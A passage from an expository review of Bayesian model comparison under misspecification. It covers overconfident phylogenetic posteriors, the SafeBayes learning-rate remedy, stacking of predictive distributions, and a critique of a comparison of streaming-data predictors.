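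The better coin does not reliably win between 0.42 and 0.6, because the two are wrong in opposite directions, whereas it does when Yang and Zhu compare coins of 0.4 and 0.42. In both comparisons, the gap in expected log loss is 0.0074 nats per toss, so the better coin leads by 7.4 nats on average over 1,000 tosses. The standard deviation of that lead is 11.5 nats for 0.42 against 0.6, but only 1.3 nats for 0.4 against 0.42, because those two coins do badly on the same tosses.

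Suppose the two models are coins that land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.6, with equal prior weight, and 1,000 tosses give 516 heads. The posterior odds in favour of the 0.6 model are then about 430,000 to 1, although its log loss is only 0.013 nats per toss lower. If the coin being tossed is fair, the next 1,000 tosses could easily reverse those odds.

The same thing can happen without any randomness. On the first 1,023 terms of the doubling-block sequence, the 0.4 coin's loss is 138 nats lower than the 0.6 coin's. The next 1,024 terms are all ones, but the two coins have equal weight again only after 341 of them.

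Yang and Zhu studied the problem because it affects biology. A phylogenetic tree shows the order in which species split from common ancestors, and biologists treat each possible tree as part of a model of the species' DNA. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave one tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999, based on 739 DNA positions. Near-certainty is now so common that biologists often report a probability only if it is below 100%. Yet different models of how DNA changes can produce conflicting trees from the same data, so some of this confidence must be misplaced.

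In one simulation, four species split from a single ancestor at the same moment, so none of the three trees that group them in pairs is right. Some DNA positions changed faster than others, but the analysis assumed that all changed at the same rate. Yang and Zhu's theory predicts that one of the three trees will then get a probability close to 100%, and that each tree is equally likely to be the one that does. Their simulations matched this prediction.

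In a more realistic simulation, one tree was true, but two of its splits came in quick succession. The analysis made the same mistake about rates. With 10,000 positions, it gave the true tree a probability below 1% in 25% of data sets and gave a false tree a probability above 99% in 16.6% of them. With enough data, the analysis eventually favors the true tree, but confident errors were too common throughout the range from 1,000 to 100,000 positions.

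Overstating the precision of the data also makes model probabilities extreme. Suppose an unbiased balance has measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1, and an analyst compares a model in which it reads too high with one in which it reads too low. The probability of "too high" falls below 1% or above 99% in 2% of large data sets if the analyst assumes the right standard deviation, but in 44% if the analyst assumes 1/3. The harm is limited here because anyone who looks at the estimated bias will see that it is close to zero under both models.

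Yang and Zhu think a method shouldn't be so sensitive to leaving the true model off the list, a mistake that everyone makes. They still take seriously the argument that Bayes' rule is working correctly and the user is at fault. For the coins, the obvious repair is to add a fair coin to the list. For species, it is to give some prior weight to simultaneous splits, but biologists may find such splits implausible, and the tree probabilities remain very sensitive to that prior.

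Huggins and Miller (2023) suggest averaging the model probabilities over many bootstrapped data sets, each made by drawing observations from the real data with replacement. For 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, this gives the 0.6 coin a probability of about 84% instead of 99.9998%. The lower figure reflects the possibility that a slightly different data set could have reversed the result. But the bootstrap treats the tosses as interchangeable, so it does not account for reversals like those in the doubling-block sequence.

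### When perfect data points spoil a regression

Wrong models can also damage predictions in a less obvious way. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulate data by tossing a fair coin for each point. After heads, $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and $y$ is random noise around zero. After tails, $x$ and $y$ are both exactly zero. The best prediction of $y$ is therefore zero at every $x$, and about half the points lie exactly on this curve. The analyst, who wants to find the curve, averages over polynomials of every degree up to 50, with a prior that favours low degrees, and assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. This family of models contains the right curve and is wrong only about the noise.

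With 100 points, the averaged curve is well away from zero at most values of $x$. The same method works well if the analyst removes the points at zero, leaving about 50, even though one would expect the points at zero to help.

Grünwald and van Ommen found the same problem in a larger experiment with 50 input variables, only four of which affect $y$. Over the first 100 observations, the average squared error was about three times the lowest possible. With 100 input variables, the predictions took longer to recover. When the assumption about the noise was right, the extra variables did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the predictions would never recover with an unlimited number of variables. Grünwald and John Langford had proved this for an artificial classification problem, but for regression the evidence comes from simulations.

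This happens because log loss determines the posterior weights, and a forecast that is very narrow at $x = 0$ has a much lower log loss on the points there. No single model in the family can be narrow at $x = 0$ and wide elsewhere, but a mixture can if it combines many wiggly, low-noise curves that all pass close to zero at $x = 0$ and disagree elsewhere.

A rough calculation shows how this can help. In the larger experiment, the noise at the ordinary points has variance 1/20, and the best single model uses a variance of 1/40 everywhere. If a forecast uses a tenth of that variance at the zero points, its log loss is lower by $\tfrac12\ln 10$, or 1.15 nats, at each of them. At an ordinary point with a forecast variance of 1/40, an extra squared error of $e$ adds $20e$ nats. The reduction at one zero point therefore offsets an extra squared error of 0.058 at one ordinary point, which would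 more than double the unavoidable 0.05.

The mixture did very well on log loss. In one run, its total loss after about 90 observations was about 30 nats lower than that of the best single model, meaning the one with the pseudo-true parameter. The mixture can't beat whichever model fits the data best in hindsight.

Such a large lead is a sign that something is wrong. If the data come from model $\theta$, the ratio of the mixture's probability $m(x)$ to the model's own $p_\theta(x)$ has an expected value of at most one. By Markov's inequality,

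$$P_\theta\bigl(m(x) \ge e^K p_\theta(x)\bigr) \le e^{-K}.$$

For a lead of 30 nats, this is less than one in ten trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that ordinary Bayesian forecasts are fine for someone who cares only about log loss. But low log loss does not guarantee accurate predictions of $y$, just as it did not prevent 100 wrong guesses on the alternating sequence.

Their remedy is to reduce the learning rate, the power to which the analyst raises the likelihood. An algorithm called SafeBayes tries a list of rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and computes the posterior before each observation. It then calculates the expected log loss on that observation for a single model drawn at random from the posterior, instead of the log loss of the mixture. SafeBayes chooses the rate with the lowest total loss.

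Suppose the models are two coins with chances of heads of 0.2 and 0.8, and each has half the posterior weight. The mixture forecasts 1/2 and loses 0.693 nats whether the outcome is heads or tails. A coin drawn at random from the posterior loses either 0.223 or 1.609 nats, which averages 0.916. Mixing therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.223 nats, but this benefit vanishes if the posterior puts all its weight on one coin. SafeBayes ignores the benefit when it chooses a learning rate, so it favours rates that put most of the posterior weight on models that forecast well individually.

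For the polynomials, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4, which means counting 100 observations as 40, and it predicted well. In the larger experiments, it needed about twice as many observations to reach the same accuracy as with a correct model, which is the best one could hope for when half the observations are uninformative. With a correct model, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

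More familiar ways to choose the learning rate, such as estimating it from the data by Bayesian methods or using leave-one-out cross-validation with log loss, did badly. Cross-validation with squared error worked, presumably because it scores what the analyst wants to predict.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their example as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. The effect is smaller but doesn't disappear if the easy points are slightly noisy. The theorem behind SafeBayes assumes independent draws from a true distribution and a limit on how much the models' probabilities can differ. It applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, rather than to the latest one. The algorithm requires only that the data have a definite order, so one can run it on any sequence, but without the theorem's guarantee.

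### Choosing weights by cross-validation

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability. On a long data set, it therefore usually relies on a single model, even if a combination would forecast better. Stacking optimizes the combination directly. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) extended stacking from point predictions to full predictive distributions.

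Each model $M_k$ forecasts each observation $x_i$ from the remaining data, $x_{-i}$. The analyst then chooses the weights that maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\sum_k w_k\,p(x_i \mid x_{-i}, M_k),$$

where no weight can be negative and the weights must add up to one. Refitting every model $n$ times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues approximate the forecasts by reweighting draws from the full posterior.

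With two coin models that give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and a record of 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, stacking gives the 0.6 model a weight of 0.58 because this makes the combined forecast 0.516. If the coin is actually fair, the expected log loss of this forecast is 0.0005 nats per toss higher than that of the ideal forecast. Model averaging forecasts 0.6, which raises the expected log loss by 0.020 nats per toss over the ideal.

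Bayes' rule could give a similar result if the analyst added every coin between 0.4 and 0.6 to the list. In general, the analyst would have to add every possible mixture of the models as a separate model. Grünwald and van Ommen say this would solve the regression problem too, but it isn't practical because it would require mixtures with any number of components.

Yao describes two further advantages of stacking. If someone adds several near-copies of a weak model, model averaging with equal prior weights gives that kind of model too much influence, while stacking can split the original weight among the copies. Stacking is also less sensitive to vague priors. Suppose observations cluster tightly around zero, and the model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean. Raising the mean's prior standard deviation from 10 to 100 hardly affects the model's later forecasts,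 but it makes the data about ten times less probable under the model, so the model's posterior odds fall by the same factor.

Yao and colleagues compared stacking with model averaging and several other methods in simulations and on real data, and recommended stacking. In a later review, Yao reports that stacking typically forecasts better than model averaging. The advantage depends on the models being wrong. If the analyst believes that one of them is true, the weights with the highest expected log score are the models' posterior probabilities.

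A weighted average can't produce every distribution. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, gives the example of convolutions, which are the distributions of sums. If the outcome is the total of two dice and each model describes a single die, every weighted average of the models gives a total of 12 zero probability.

Fixed weights can also keep stacking from using a pattern in the data. On the alternating sequence, stacking gives equal weight to coins with chances of 0.1 and 0.9 of a one, so the forecast is always 1/2. Yao describes a version in which the weights depend on other information, with a prior that limits how freely they vary. If the weights depend on the previous digit, the 0.9 coin can get all the weight after a zero and the 0.1 coin all the weight after a one. The log loss then falls from 0.693 to 0.105 nats per term.

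The main weakness of stacking is that it assumes future observations are exchangeable with past ones. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* that leave-one-out scores depend on this assumption. The scores can therefore mislead when the data have temporal or spatial structure that the models miss, or when important events are rare.

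Suppose that the data so far are five ones. Under one model, every term is certain to be a one. Under the other, the terms are tosses of a coin with an unknown chance of giving a one, and the prior on that chance is uniform. When one observation is left out, the first model forecasts it with probability 1 and the coin model with probability 5/6. Stacking therefore gives the first model all the weight, and would do so for any number of ones. If the next term is a zero, the stacked forecast will have given it probability zero, so the log loss is infinite.

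Model averaging is safer than stacking here. With equal prior weights, the model that is certain of ones has a posterior probability of 6/7 after five ones, and the combined forecast gives a probability of 1/49 that the next outcome is a zero. On any sequence, the total log loss of this average is at most 0.69 nats more than the coin model's, while stacking has no comparable guarantee.

Stacking does not help on the doubling-block sequence either. After 1,023 terms, a third of which are ones, both methods give essentially all the weight to the 0.4 coin. In the following run of 1,024 ones, stacking starts to shift its weights after 114 terms and finishes after 682, while model averaging switches abruptly after about 341. Each method's total log loss over the run is about 661 nats. Scoring only forecasts made from earlier terms would lead to the same weights, because the two coins' forecasts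 never depend on the data.

Cross-validation also requires more data to detect small differences between models. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is 0.51, the posterior standard deviation for that chance falls to 0.01 after about 2,500 tosses. Vehtari and colleagues expect that stacking would need far more tosses to confidently favor a model with an unknown chance of heads over a fair-coin model. They attribute this need for more data to not trusting any model. The trade-off is reasonable when the data come from a stable source.

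### Twelve predictors on six real streams

Clarke and Chanda tested their methods on real data that they regard as plausibly lacking a true distribution. They ran 12 predictors on six streams, using the first 10,000 values of five streams and 5,000 values of the other. They used the first 10% of each stream to get the predictors started. After that, each predictor gave a single number as its prediction of the next value, and Clarke and Chanda compared the predictors' average absolute errors.

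A predictor for streaming data should be able to process each value once and discard it. Some of the methods couldn't do this, so Clarke and Chanda ran them on 200 cluster centres that summarise the data so far and change as new values arrive. They tested the faster methods with and without the cluster centres.

#### How the predictors work

Four of the predictors use the Count-Min sketch, which estimates frequencies with randomly chosen hash functions. For measurements that can take any value, Clarke and Chanda divide the range into intervals and use the sketch to count how many values fall in each. The prediction is the mean or median of the resulting distribution. On most streams they used 200 intervals and 25 hash functions with 50 counters each. Counting the 200 intervals directly would have taken less memory than these 1,250 counters. In this test, the median version is in effect an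 approximate running median.

Three predictors use Gaussian processes. The basic version has a prior mean of zero and assumes that the underlying values at neighbouring positions have a correlation of 0.8, with noise that has the same variance as those values. For a long stream, its formula gives a prediction of 0.3 times the latest value plus 0.15 times the one before, and so on, halving each time. These weights add up to 0.6, so if every value were 10, the prediction would be 6. In the test, the input was the list of cluster centres instead of the stream itself, so the order of that list determines which value the formula, as written, treats as the latest.

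The version with random bias is again equivalent to a Gaussian process with a constant mean and extra noise. Clarke and Chanda estimate the mean from the data and set $\delta$, which controls the size of the biases, to 0.1. This increases the noise variance by only 1%, so the main difference from the basic version is the estimated mean. They had tried to choose $\delta$ by maximum likelihood, but the best value was almost always the smallest one allowed, which suggests that the data gave little support for the extra randomness. The third version lets the bias have a different mean for each observation. The next mean can't be estimated before the next value arrives, so this version uses the average of the earlier means.

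The Dirichlet-process predictor comes from a prior over whole distributions. With the settings in the test, it adds one imaginary observation halfway between the smallest and largest values so far, then predicts the average. If ten observations average 6 and range from 0 to 20, the prediction is 70/11, or about 6.4. For long streams, this predictor and the Shtarkov predictor with normal experts both give practically the sample mean. The conformal predictor gives the midpoint of an 85% prediction interval based on a normal model.

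#### Results

To test stability, Clarke and Chanda added random noise to the data and recalculated the errors. They wanted predictors whose error was low on the original data and rose slowly as the noise increased. They judged this from graphs, and gave a predictor one point for each stream on which it seemed to be among the best.

| Stream | Predictors described as best |
|---|---|
| Walmart sales | Median sketch, with and without clusters |
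| Prices in Istanbul shopping malls | Median sketch with clusters; Gaussian process without bias and with separate biases |
| Accelerometer readings | Median sketch without clusters; Gaussian process with random bias |
| Real estate: assessed value divided by sale price | Median sketch with clusters; Gaussian process without bias and with separate biases |
| Car park occupancy in Birmingham | Median sketch without clusters |
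| Daily rainfall in Colombia | Median sketch without clusters; Gaussian process with random bias |

In Clarke and Chanda's informal count, the median sketch scored five points without clusters and two with them. The three Gaussian-process predictors also scored two each, and the other seven predictors scored none. The table instead follows their descriptions of the individual streams, which give the two versions of the median sketch four and three points. Clarke and Chanda conclude that Gaussian processes and methods based on hash functions are likely to do better than the other two classes on such data, but they stress that the scoring was subjective and that they tried only simple versions of the other methods.

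Some version of the median sketch is among the best on every stream, but the error measure, average absolute error, favours it. The median is the constant that minimises average absolute error, while the mean minimises squared error. Suppose nine sales are worth 10 and one is worth 500. Predicting the mean, 59, gives an average absolute error of 88, and predicting the median, 10, gives 49. Predicting 0.6 times the mean gives 69, which may help explain why a Gaussian process that pulls its predictions towards zero did well on some streams. Predictors that aim at the mean were at a disadvantage whether or not the data had a distribution, and the ranking might have been quite different with squared error.

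Clarke and Chanda also ruled out predictors whose error stayed flat as they added noise, because they considered these insensitive to the data. On both streams that they discuss in detail, this excluded the Shtarkov, Dirichlet-process and conformal predictors. The rule is questionable, because it is usually good for a low error to stay low when noise is added. On the Istanbul data, the error of the Gaussian process without bias initially fell as the noise increased. Clarke and Chanda don't know why, but they say that if they were modelling the data, they would take this as a sign that the model was wrong and could be improved.

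The comparison doesn't include a simple baseline, such as repeating the last value. That would be a natural baseline for the Birmingham data, because car parks usually fill and empty gradually.

Clarke and Chanda chose the streams because they look complex, and the test doesn't show that the streams lack a distribution. They prove that, for any stream, the sketch's estimated frequencies approach the exact ones as its settings and the amount of data grow. But the result that these frequencies approach a true distribution assumes independent draws from one. They acknowledge that they take good behaviour in that case as a reason to trust the method when there is no distribution.

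The test also didn't evaluate the probabilities in a Bayesian forecast. A Gaussian process gives a full predictive distribution, but the test scored only its centre, and the predictor with the most points isn't Bayesian. The full distributions could have been scored by log loss on the same streams.
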